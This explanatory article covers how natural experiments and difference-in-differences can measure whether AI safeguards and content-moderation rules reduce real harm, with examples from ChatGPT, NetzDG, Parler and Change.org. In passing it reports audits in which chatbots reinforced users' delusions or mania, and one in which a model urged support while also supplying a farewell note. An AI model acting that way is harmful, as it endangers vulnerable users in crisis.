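# Measuring the real-world effects of AI safeguards with natural experiments

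## What it means to measure the effect of a safeguard

AI safeguards are the measures that developers add to a deployed AI system to make it less harmful. Some are part of the model, as when companies train chatbots to refuse requests for weapon designs or to answer a suicidal user with care. Others work around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, an age check, or a banner with the number of a crisis line. Developers also set a usage policy, which says who may use the system and for what, and they enforce it, for instance by banning the accounts of people who run scams. These safeguards affect many people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT, its chatbot, each week.

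Most published tests of safeguards examine how a model answers. Measuring whether a safeguard reduces harm to people is harder, because researchers can't observe the same people over the same period both with and without it. Economists and epidemiologists face the same problem when they study laws and health programmes. One of their tools is the natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control expose some people to a change and not others, in a way that allows a fair comparison. Social scientists have used natural experiments to study content moderation on social media, and the same designs can be used to study AI products.

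### From response to harm

A person might tell a chatbot that they want to die. The model responds, and the person then might phone a crisis line, wake a friend, reword the question or close the app. Later, they may or may not be injured or die. Each step only partly determines the next. A user may ignore an excellent answer, and a poor answer may make no difference to someone who had already decided to call a doctor.

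Most safeguards act on the chatbot's response, but some act later. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify when its automated systems and trained reviewers see cause for concern. Testing the chatbot's replies would measure none of this feature's effect.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divided safety evaluation along similar lines, into three layers: the system's capability, its interaction with people, and its impact on wider systems such as the economy or public debate. In their example of misinformation, a test can show that a model produces false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who reads them and in what setting. Whether public knowledge suffers also depends on things like fact-checkers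 and trusted institutions. In their account, capability tests can give early warning of harm but do not assess the harm itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or conversations with a rule for scoring the answers. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, is a benchmark that measures only a model's responses.

An audit tests a system more widely, often from outside the company, but it too usually measures only the system's output. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an audit of more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 kinds of behaviour. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for older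 ones such as GPT-4o. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots and also found fewer worrying replies from newer models. These are large improvements in what the models write, but because the users were simulated, the audits can't show whether real users would go on to call someone or get hurt.

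Harm statistics, at the other end of the chain, include deaths, hospital admissions and reports from people who say that a product hurt them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 such reports, in which users or their relatives linked a chatbot to delusions, isolation, hospital admission, job loss and other harms. The researchers could not verify the reports, which came from people who had sought out a place to report harm, and they presented the findings as an early signal that cannot establish how common the harm is or what caused it. Such signals can still be useful. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that an American database of adverse events helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage for young men. But reports alone cannot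 give a rate of harm, because they don't include the number of people who used the product. Official death counts cover everybody but seldom record what a chatbot wrote.

So the two kinds of evidence don't show what happens in the middle of the chain. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues note that by December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. A researcher has to compare people to connect a change in responses with a change in harm.

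### The counterfactual and the treatment effect

Suppose a company adds a panel with a crisis line number to its chatbot, and a month later four users fill in a questionnaire that scores their distress from 0 to 20. Y(1) is a user's score with the panel, and Y(0) is the score the same user would have had that month without it. The treatment effect for that user is Y(1) minus Y(0).

| User | Y(0), without the panel | Y(1), with the panel | Effect, Y(1) − Y(0) |
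|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| Ben | 14 | 11 | −3 |
| Cleo | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Average | 10 | 8.5 | −1.5 |

The panel helps Ana and Ben, does nothing for Cleo and slightly upsets Dev. On average, it lowers distress by 1.5 points. No researcher could fill in this whole table, because each person either gets the panel or does not. If Ana gets it, a researcher can record her score of 12 but cannot observe her counterfactual, the 16 she would have scored had the company not made the change. Every method for measuring effects estimates these missing scores, usually as an average over many people.

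The obvious substitute is to look at people who went without. Let the four users decide for themselves whether to switch the panel on. Ana and Ben, who are in a bad way, do so, while Cleo and Dev do not bother. An analyst then sees an average of 11.5 among those with the panel and 5 among those without, and might conclude that the panel adds 6.5 points of distress. In truth it lowered Ana's and Ben's scores by 3.5 points on average. The error comes from the gap that would have existed anyway, 15 against 5:

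6.5 (observed difference) = −3.5 (effect on Ana and Ben) + 10 (selection)

Selection means that the people who receive a treatment differ from those who do not in ways that are related to the outcome. Here selection is large enough to make a beneficial treatment look harmful.

The same is probably true of real chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* surveyed adolescents and young adults and found that 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 27.7 percent of those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed Belgians who used chatbots for this purpose. Of the 73 students in their sample, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment. The participants were volunteers,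 so the exact share is unreliable, but the pattern is consistent with the American figures. A raw comparison of users with non-users would probably find more illness among the users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

A confounder is something other than the change under study that also affects the outcome, so an analyst can mistake its effect for that of the change. Suppose the company gives the panel to all four users in January. Their scores averaged 13 in December, a hard month for them, and average 8.5 in January with the panel. The season is a confounder here, because the average would have fallen to 10 after the holidays even without the panel. The panel therefore accounts for only 1.5 points of the 4.5-point drop. With AI products, a new model or a burst of press coverage could confound the comparison in the same way.

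The third difficulty is spillover, in which the change affects people or places that the researcher counts as unaffected. If Ana sends the crisis line number to Ben, who has no panel, his score no longer shows how he would have done without the panel's influence. When a safeguard also helps people in the comparison group, the comparison understates its effect. The table rests on the assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Displacement, in which harmful activity moves to another service instead of stopping, also violates this assumption.

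### Trials, natural experiments and before-and-after comparisons

A randomised trial removes selection because the researcher decides by lot who gets the panel, instead of letting users choose. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in every respect, including those nobody measured. The outcomes in the group without the panel therefore show how the other group would have fared, on average, without it. A company can run such a trial by keeping a holdout group, a random set of users who do not yet receive a change.

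*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "natural experiment" broadly, for any event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with more and less exposure. The classic case is the London physician John Snow's nineteenth-century study of cholera, which *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021) describes. Two companies supplied water to the same districts. The Lambeth company had moved its intake pipe upstream on the Thames, but the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not. Which company served a given house was close to a matter of chance. Far fewer of Lambeth's customers died, which was strong evidence that water carried the disease. Snow could make this comparison without finding two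 identical households, because the two groups of households differed in little besides their water.

By the same reasoning, averages over comparable groups of real users allow a controlled comparison without any conversation being repeated. Transluce remarks that only simulation allows such a comparison, because real users never repeat a conversation exactly, but this applies to comparisons of single conversations.

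A simple before-and-after comparison has no second group. When Scotland's government set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol in 2018, researchers used England, which had no such rule, as the second group. They compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries before and after the change. If they had looked only at Scotland, they would have attributed to the policy anything else that changed these outcomes after 2018, including the pandemic that began two years later. The pandemic also struck England, so it appears in both trends.

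Some divisions of a population are less fair than the one Snow found. De Vocht and colleagues describe a "continuum of plausibility", from changes that affect people almost at random to changes where exposure depends closely on who people are. One of their examples is a fast-food chain that chose to print calorie counts on its menus. A study can compare its customers with those of other chains, but the two groups may differ in ways that no one recorded. An AI company that voluntarily adds a safeguard is more like the fast-food chain than Snow's water company. It decides when to add the safeguard, often when complaints are high, and people choose whether to use its product. Researchers therefore need to find out how the exposure came about before trusting a comparison based on it.

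### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that undesired responses fell by 65 to 80 percent after the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3. The update was intended to help the model recognise distress better, calm conversations down and point people towards professional help. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work.

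OpenAI wrote guides, called taxonomies, to good and bad model behaviour in sensitive conversations, and estimated how often its model's replies did not fully comply with them. It estimated that in real traffic such replies became 65 percent rarer in challenging conversations about mental health problems such as psychosis and mania, 65 percent rarer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent rarer where users showed emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, but OpenAI wrote the guides, trained the model to follow them and did the counting. The figures therefore measure how much closer ChatGPT came to OpenAI's own idea of a good reply.

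The baseline, given in a footnote, is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15, seven weeks before the update. The clinicians instead compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, on more than 1,800 responses and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers. OpenAI presents this result as consistent with the traffic figures. The new model did better in both comparisons, but the baselines were different.

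The reductions are also proportions, and the announcement does not give the underlying rates. A fall from 10 percent of replies to 3.5 percent and a fall from 1 percent to 0.35 percent are both reductions of 65 percent, but they involve very different numbers of people. The conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people out of a billion users. It warned that small differences in how it detects these conversations can change its numbers considerably.

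OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a cleaner comparison, in which both versions of the model took the same tests and other language models graded the replies. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 93 percent on the mental health test and from 51 to 98 percent on the emotional reliance test. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Some of the gain may come from that choice of cases. A model's replies vary between attempts, so even an unchanged model would tend to score higher when retested on cases it had failed. But a jump this large is hard to explain without a real change in the model.

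OpenAI reports that clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people judging by coin toss would agree half the time. Experts share a standard to some extent, but they disagree on about one reply in four, so a fall in "undesired" replies depends partly on whose judgement the taxonomy follows.

Around the same time, OpenAI also widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break in long sessions. The company attributes its 65 percent figure for suicide and self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together. Rerouting can also alter which conversations a model receives, so the mix of traffic may differ before and after the change. The traffic figures are therefore a before-and-after comparison with several treatments at once and no control group.

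These doubts all concern the first link in the chain. Even if they were resolved, we would not know whether anyone was better off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bad replies fall from 10,000 to 3,500 in 100,000 conversations with people in crisis. If a bad reply, compared with a good one, causes one extra medical emergency in every thousand cases, the change prevents six or seven emergencies. If people in crisis pay little attention to what the chatbot writes, it prevents none. If the more cautious replies drive some users to a worse source of advice, emergencies could rise. Bad replies fall by 65 percent in all three cases. OpenAI published nothing in October 2025 on what users did after the conversation, so readers cannot tell from its figures which case applies.

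Even a count of replies can miss what matters to the user. Axios' *Study* (2026), reporting on an audit by Transluce, said that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same response, as when a model urges the user to seek support and also supplies the farewell note. A grader has to decide how to mark such a reply, but its effect depends on which part the user acts on.

### What users would do otherwise

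When a safeguard only changes the wording of a reply, the counterfactual is fairly clear, because it is the same person getting the old reply in the same conversation. It is less clear when a safeguard refuses a request or blocks a user, who may then turn to another chatbot, search the web, see a professional or drop the matter. The effect of the refusal is the difference between what ChatGPT would have written and what the user finds instead. The refusal may do harm if the user turns to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, but it may do more good than any reply could have if the user sees a good therapist.

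*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a post by a researcher who blogs as benmtappin, collects experiments in which the result depends on the comparison. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell about as much after the chatbot as after the stranger and did not fall in the other two groups, so the chatbot looks helpful only when compared with those two. In another, people who explored crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. In a four-week trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, users' symptoms clearly improved compared with those of a control group on a waiting list. Critics objected that waiting for treatment can make people feel worse, which would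 inflate the apparent benefit.

In these experiments, the researchers set the alternative. Outside the laboratory people choose it themselves, and there is little evidence on what they choose. Some comes from former users of Ash, a free chatbot for emotional support that was withdrawn from the British market in January 2026. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) asked them where they had mainly turned since. The most common answer was general-purpose AI tools, at 27.1 percent, and 26 percent had sought no support at all. Another 8.1 percent had turned to private therapists and 4.9 percent to the National Health Service, so about one in eight had turned mainly to professionals.

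Sixty percent of the survey's respondents said their access to support had become worse, but without a comparable group that kept Ash, we can't tell how they would have felt had the app stayed. Only 5.3 percent of the people invited responded, and they had used Ash for a median of 10 sessions, compared with 2 among those who didn't respond. Most of the authors worked for the company that makes Ash and had an interest in showing that users missed it.

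## Laws and rule changes: comparing places and groups over time

The survey of former Ash users had no comparison group. When a law or company rule takes effect in one place but not in another, the second place can serve as the comparison group. Researchers subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group, a design called difference-in-differences. The fullest example is a 2017 German law against online hate, because economists have followed its effects from tweets to attacks on refugees. A newer study applies the design to an AI writing tool.

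### Two countries, two periods

Suppose one country passes a law that makes platforms remove hateful posts, and its neighbour does not. The numbers here are invented.

| Hateful posts per 1,000 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the law | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Neighbour | 48 | 46 | −2 |
| Difference | 2 | −6 | −8 |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall of 10 to the law. Comparing the two countries afterwards would give −6, which ignores that the first country started 2 points higher. Difference-in-differences uses the neighbour's change to estimate that, without the law, the first country would have gone from 50 to 48. It went to 40, so the estimated effect is −8.

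This calculation relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. The groups don't have to start at the same level, but when they start far apart, measuring the change in percentages instead of points can reverse the answer. Suppose the neighbour's figure had instead fallen from 10 to 5. If hateful posts would have dropped by 5 points in both countries without the law, the counterfactual is 45 and the law lowered them by 5. If they would have halved in both, the counterfactual is 25 and the law raised them by 15.

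With many places and periods, researchers run a regression instead of subtracting by hand:

Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + δ·D(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Y(i,t) is the outcome in place i at time t. The unit effect α(i) is a constant for each place that captures its permanent differences from the others. The time effect λ(t) captures changes common to every place at time t. D(i,t) is 1 where and when the law applies and 0 otherwise, δ is the estimated effect of the law, and ε(i,t) is the remaining noise. In the table, the unit effects are 50 and 48, the time effect is −2 and δ is −8, so the model gives 50 − 2 − 8 = 40 for the country with the law. The regression also gives a standard error and lets researchers add control variables.

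Researchers can check whether the groups' trends were parallel before the law, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. In an event study, they estimate the difference between the groups in each period, relative to the difference in the last period before the law, and plot the results. If the trends were parallel, the points before the law lie near zero. If hate was already falling faster in the first country, those points slope downwards, and a simple estimate of the law's effect would include a decline that was already under way. A flat line before the law is encouraging but not conclusive, because the estimates may be too imprecise to reveal a drift, and something else may happen on the same date as the law.

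### NetzDG and hateful tweets

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied to social media platforms with more than two million registered users in the country. When a user reported a clearly illegal post, the platform had 24 hours to remove it, or seven days in harder cases. Fines could reach 50 million euros. The law took effect in October 2017, and penalties applied from January 1, 2018. The European Union's Digital Services Act has since replaced NetzDG, according to HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024).

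*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021; last revised March 2023) compared Twitter users in Germany with users elsewhere, mostly in Austria. The researchers chose followers of two far-right parties, the Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Freedom Party of Austria, and located them using profile information. The 602 users in Germany and 735 outside it wrote about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion between July 2016 and June 2019. The researchers scored each tweet from 0 to 100 on several scales using Google's Perspective, a program that rates how offensive readers would find a text. The average toxicity scores form a two-by-two table of real data.

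| Average toxicity of tweets | Before January 2018 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in Germany | 45.4 | 42.0 | −3.4 |
| Users outside Germany | 40.3 | 42.8 | +2.5 |
| Difference | 5.1 | −0.8 | −5.9 |

The regression compares users with themselves by including a separate constant for each one, and it gives a much smaller effect of −2.15 points, or about 5 percent of the average score. Fewer than half of the users tweeted on these subjects in both periods, and much of the raw difference probably came from changes in who was tweeting. Scores for severe toxicity and insults fell by similar amounts, and the score for identity attacks fell by 2.6 points. The score for threats did not change measurably. The number of tweets that were very likely to be identity attacks fell by 11 percent, or about one tweet per user every three months.

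The result passed several checks. The quarterly estimates showed no systematic difference in trends before 2018. When Andres and Slivko pretended that the law had started in January 2017, they found no effect. Matching users on their earlier toxicity and activity gave similar estimates. The same users' tweets on other subjects did not become less toxic, which is consistent with platforms enforcing the law mainly against hate speech.

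The table also shows that part of the estimated effect comes from the rise in toxicity outside Germany. For identity attacks the rise was larger, from 52.8 to 58.6, and accounts for about 70 percent of the raw difference. This is a weakness because the estimate is right only if German users would also have become more hateful without the law. The Freedom Party joined Austria's government in December 2017, two weeks before the study's start date for the law, and that may have changed how the party's followers wrote about migration. The regression accounts for election days and terrorist attacks, but not for the change of government.

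Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, avoid this problem by comparing groups of German-language users with each other. They collected more than 800,000 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for refugee. In one comparison, the affected group was the quarter of users whose tweets were most toxic before the law. The toxicity of their tweets fell by 19 percent of the average score, relative to other users. In the other comparison, the affected group was AfD followers, and the fall was 5 percent.

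The 19 percent figure is probably too high. Some people land in the most toxic quarter because of a few unusually angry tweets, and they will tend to look calmer later even if no law is passed, an effect called regression to the mean. An event study cannot rule this out here, because the researchers chose the group using the whole period before the law, so the artificial drop would begin exactly when the law did. The estimated effect also grows as the definition of a toxic user becomes more extreme, but either a real effect or regression to the mean would produce that pattern. The 5 percent figure is more trustworthy because it is for AfD followers, who were not selected by their past toxicity.

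That figure changed between drafts. Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller (2022), the first version under the same title, estimated a fall of 8 percent among AfD followers, and the second, by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023), estimated 4 percent. The set of tweets and the details of the regression also changed between versions. All the versions find a decline, and the latest estimate is close to the one from the comparison with Austria, so a fall of around 5 percent in the toxicity of far-right tweets about refugees and migration is reasonably well supported.

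How the fall came about is less clear. Both teams could collect only tweets that were still online, so Twitter may have deleted more tweets or people may have written more carefully. Andres and Slivko favour the second explanation because deletion should mainly affect the most hateful tweets, but those changed less consistently than each user's typical tweet, which became milder.

The average score of these tweets fell from about 43 to about 41, which may be hard for anyone on the platform to notice. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* reports interviews with civil society organisations, which thought NetzDG had done little to make online hate rarer or less visible. Their impression is compatible with a fall of this size.

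### From tweets to attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also asked whether fewer refugees were attacked. They used 10,080 incidents from 2016 to 2019 recorded by two refugee-support organisations, about three-quarters of them from police data. Most were damage to refugee housing, and 1,693 were assaults. They counted the incidents in each of 4,466 municipalities for each quarter.

NetzDG applied to all of Germany, so the researchers had no unaffected municipalities to use as a comparison group. Instead, they compared places by their exposure to far-right social media. They measured exposure by counting people who had interacted with the AfD's Facebook page by October 2017 and whose home towns could be found, 34,389 in total. The average municipality had three such users per 10,000 inhabitants, with a standard deviation of about two. If online hate leads to attacks, a law that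 reduces it should reduce attacks most where more people were reading it. The design measures only this extra reduction in more exposed places, because the time effects absorb any effect the law had on every municipality equally.

Attacks fell by about 1 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. This main estimate changed only from 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points between drafts, and the latest version rounds it to 1 percent. It also changed little when the researchers controlled for election results, internet access, the number of refugees and other local characteristics, or measured exposure by Twitter followers instead. In the event study, attacks followed similar trends in more and less exposed places until the law took effect.

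But the 1 percent figure understates the effect that the regression implies. The researchers transformed the number of attacks with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers, so a small change in it approximates a percentage change. Near zero, however, the function almost equals the number itself, so a small change in it approximates a change in the number of attacks. The average municipality had only 0.19 attacks per quarter before the law. The researchers' regression on the plain count gives a fall of 0.022 attacks, about 12 percent of that average.

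An effect of 12 percent is harder to believe. Earlier work by Müller and Schwarz had linked one standard deviation of the same exposure to a 10 percent higher chance of an attack in a given week. The law would have had to eliminate that entire association while making AfD followers' tweets only 5 percent less toxic. This could happen if platforms removed the few posts that contributed most to attacks, such as calls to gather outside a refugee home. Otherwise, part of the fall must have another cause.

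One possible explanation for the larger fall in exposed places is that the regression measures changes in counts rather than percentages. Attacks roughly halved across Germany between the two periods. Over the whole study, the most exposed fourth of municipalities averaged 0.33 attacks every three months and the least exposed fourth averaged 0.04. If attacks halved everywhere, they would fall by about 0.17 in the most exposed places and 0.02 in the least exposed, so a regression on counts would show a larger fall in exposed places even if the law had no effect. The controls for population and voting reduce this problem. The event study is also evidence against this explanation, because attacks had already fallen from their early 2016 peak without more and less exposed places diverging. A Poisson regression would be a more direct test, because it compares proportional changes and can handle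 the many zeros.

The end of the refugee crisis might also have calmed far-right areas in particular. Jiménez Durán and colleagues reply that it should then have calmed places with many AfD voters too, but attacks rose there relative to other places once they controlled for Facebook exposure. The sign of that relationship depends on the choice of controls, which weakens their reply. In Schwarz and colleagues' first draft, the coefficient on AfD votes was negative in the preferred regression and turned positive only when the researchers added more controls.

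Other evidence is consistent with the main result. In the first draft, the researchers found no comparable fall in theft, robbery or drug offences. In the latest version, they also compare Germany with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that matches Germany's hate crime figures before the law. They find about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this comparison predicts. Lithuania makes up 55 percent of the mix, but the result holds without it. Survey answers show no sign that social media users came to think better of refugees, so the researchers suspect that the law made attacks harder to organise. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, but the researchers could count the attackers in only 9 percent of cases. Group attacks were also more common to begin with, so the law may not have reduced them by a larger proportion.

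The combined evidence makes some reduction in attacks plausible, but the size of that reduction is uncertain. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán add in *Moderating Without Censuring* that a similar law might not have the same effect elsewhere.

### Parler's new rules

Companies also change their own rules. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, did little moderation until the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Apple and Google then removed it from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. It returned in February with stricter rules. Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, collected 17 million posts from the following eleven months and compared them with posts from the eleven months before the shutdown. Their control group was a random sample of about 27,000 English-language tweets a day. Every kind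 of toxicity they measured fell on Parler relative to Twitter. Users also shared fewer links to conspiracy sites, but more links to other questionable sources.

The comparison uses Twitter to account for how events such as elections affected online speech in general. But Parler's users cared far more about American politics than the average person tweeting in English. The period before the shutdown included a presidential election and the dispute over its result, so toxicity would probably have fallen more on Parler than on Twitter under any rules. This would lead the comparison to overstate the effect of Parler's rules. Twitter also removed many accounts after January 6. If this made Twitter less toxic, it biases the comparison in the other direction, toward understating the effect.

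The shutdown is another confounder. The researchers started from a list of 4 million users but could collect later posts from only 432,654. The results therefore describe people who came back after a month's absence, who may have been less attached to the old Parler than those who left. The study is good evidence that Parler became milder, but it can't separate the effect of the new rules from the effects of everything else that happened to the site that winter.

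### An AI writing tool on Change.org

A staged rollout, in which a company releases a feature to some users before others, can give a cleaner comparison. In 2023, the petition website Change.org added a tool that uses an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description. People in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on October 2, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used Australia as the control group and registered their main analysis in advance.

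The tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, from a starting point of 110, and made its language harder by one and a half school grades. It also made petitions more alike, raising a measure of their average similarity by 23 percent. Independent raters judged petitions from the period with the tool to be better written and more persuasive, so the tool would have looked successful if judged by writing quality alone. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The true effect may be zero or somewhat harmful, but a large improvement is unlikely.

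The study works well partly because the website was much the same in all four countries and the researchers confirmed the launch dates with the company. They measured the effect of having access to the tool, not of using it, which avoids selection because nobody in Australia could choose to have the tool early. They estimate that people used the tool for more than half of the petitions written with access to it. Australians could still use ChatGPT, but so could people in the other countries, and general AI use before the launch was similar across the countries.

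The comparison still has weaknesses. Change.org had been testing versions of the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. The researchers left those weeks out because they couldn't tell who had access, so the "before" period ends half a year before the "after" period begins. This gives the countries more time to diverge for reasons unrelated to the tool. Australians also voted in a constitutional referendum on October 14, which could have changed what they petitioned about. A further analysis that added New Zealand and India as controls gave consistent results, which makes it less likely that events in Australia alone explain the findings.

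### Affected controls, early reactions and few places

NetzDG may have affected Austrians too. When someone in Germany reports a tweet, Twitter first checks it against its own rules and can delete it worldwide if it breaks them. In their first draft, Andres and Slivko reported spillovers to users outside Germany. Such spillovers make the estimated effect too small. Displacement makes the estimate too large if people who can no longer post hate in one place post it in the control group instead, because hate then rises there. Studies of banned Reddit communities also face this problem.

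People can also react to a rule before it starts. Germany's justice minister published a draft of NetzDG in March 2017, nine months before the fines took effect. If platforms in the invented example had begun removing posts early, so that the "before" figure was 47 instead of 50, the estimate would shrink from −8 to −5. To guard against this, Andres and Slivko left out the six months before January 2018 and got similar results.

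Timing is a harder problem for the hate crime results. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) describes the law's effects as instant. In the first draft, attacks fell significantly in the last quarter of 2017, one quarter before the fall in toxic tweets became significant. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that Facebook acted faster than Twitter, citing European Union figures from December 2017, when Facebook removed over 80 percent of reported hate speech and Twitter 45 percent. This explanation is reasonable, but they had no Facebook posts to test it with.

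The number of affected places matters more than the number of posts. The comparison with Austria covers 160,000 tweets, but it is essentially a comparison of one country with the law and one without it. A national event that changes the mood of all Austrian users does not average out, however many users are in the sample. Standard errors calculated as if each user were independent ignore this risk and make the estimate look too certain. The Parler data have the same problem because they cover hundreds of days but only one affected platform, and studies of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT have it too.

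A common remedy is to pretend that each unaffected place had the law and see how often the estimated "effect" is as large as the real one. Jiménez Durán and colleagues did this with their synthetic control, and Germany's fall in hate crimes stood out from the changes in the 21 other countries, with a p-value of 0.045. That is the smallest value possible with 22 countries (1 in 22), so this test could not have given stronger evidence, however large the effect was.

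### When the measuring tool makes mistakes

All the studies of online hate rely on Perspective, which scores "I don't like refugees" at 0.41 and "refugees are trash" at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures rudeness, not illegality, and it makes mistakes. Some of these mistakes cancel out in a difference-in-differences comparison. For example, if Perspective scores Austrian expressions too high, it does so both before and after the law.

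The error doesn't cancel if the law changes how people write. Suppose the true number of hateful posts stays at 62.5 per 1,000. At first, the classifier catches 80 percent of them and counts 50. Then users learn to use coded language, and it catches only 64 percent and counts 40. The measured fall is the same as in the invented table.

Andres and Slivko looked for such evasion and found that German users did not start posting more images, videos or links than the control group. They could not check what the images showed or whether words had acquired new meanings. For the Parler study, two people labelled 200 random posts, and Kumarswamy and colleagues report substantial agreement with Perspective. A stronger check would have people label a random sample from each group in each period, without knowing the group or period, to see whether the classifier's error rate changed. The hate crime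 study doesn't have this problem, because its main outcome is a count of recorded incidents.

### When places adopt a rule at different times

NetzDG began everywhere in Germany at once, but many rules and products reach different places at different times. The regression with unit and time effects can fail in these cases, although researchers long assumed it could handle them. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) explains the failure. The regression's estimate is a weighted average of all possible two-by-two comparisons, some of which use places that already have the rule as controls for places that adopt it later.

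Suppose, again with invented numbers, that country A adopts a law in month 2 and country B adopts it in month 3. The law lowers hateful posts by 4 in its first month and by 12 in its second, as platforms get better at enforcing it. Nothing else changes.

| Hateful posts per 1,000 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 | 46 | 38 |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 46 |

From month 1 to month 2, hateful posts fall by 4 in A and stay the same in B, so comparing the two correctly gives an effect of −4. From month 2 to month 3, B adopts the law and its hateful posts fall by 4, while A's fall by another 8 because its law is working better. With A as the control, B's law appears to have raised hateful posts by 4. The standard regression weights the two comparisons equally and estimates an effect of zero, even though the law lowered hateful posts wherever it applied.

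Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, proposed a solution. Researchers estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period, using only places that do not yet have the rule as controls, and then average these effects with weights they choose. In the example, this gives −4 for A in month 2 but no estimate for month 3, because both countries have the law by then. If a third country without the law had stayed at 50 throughout, the method would also recover −12 for A and −4 for B in month 3. Corpus and colleagues estimated effects of this kind for each week and ended their comparison when Australia got the tool, so no country that already had the tool served as a control.

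The standard regression can give similarly distorted results when a study compares places by degree of exposure, as the hate crime study did, and the effect of exposure varies between places. Jiménez Durán and colleagues therefore also compared municipalities above and below the median exposure, and again found a larger fall in the more exposed half.

### How wrong the trends would have to be

The parallel trends assumption is never exactly true. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) showed how to calculate what a violation would do to the result. The method uses the period before the law as a guide to how far two groups tend to drift apart on their own.

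In the example with an estimated effect of −8, suppose that before the law, the gap between the two countries never moved by more than 2 points from one period to the next. If, without the law, the gap would have moved by at most 2 points in the first period afterward, the true effect lies between −10 and −6. If it could have moved by twice as much, the range is −12 to −4. The range reaches zero only if the gap could have moved by four times as much. Researchers can report this break-even multiple, and readers can decide whether a change that large is believable. The ranges widen in later periods because the changes can add up, and a full analysis also includes the statistical uncertainty in each estimate.

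A second version suits groups whose trends already differed. If the first country's outcome had been falling by 1 point more per period than its neighbour's, researchers assume that this difference in trends would have continued, which changes the estimate from −8 to −7. They then allow the difference in trends to change by up to a chosen amount. If that limit is 3 points per period, the effect in the first period lies between −10 and −4.

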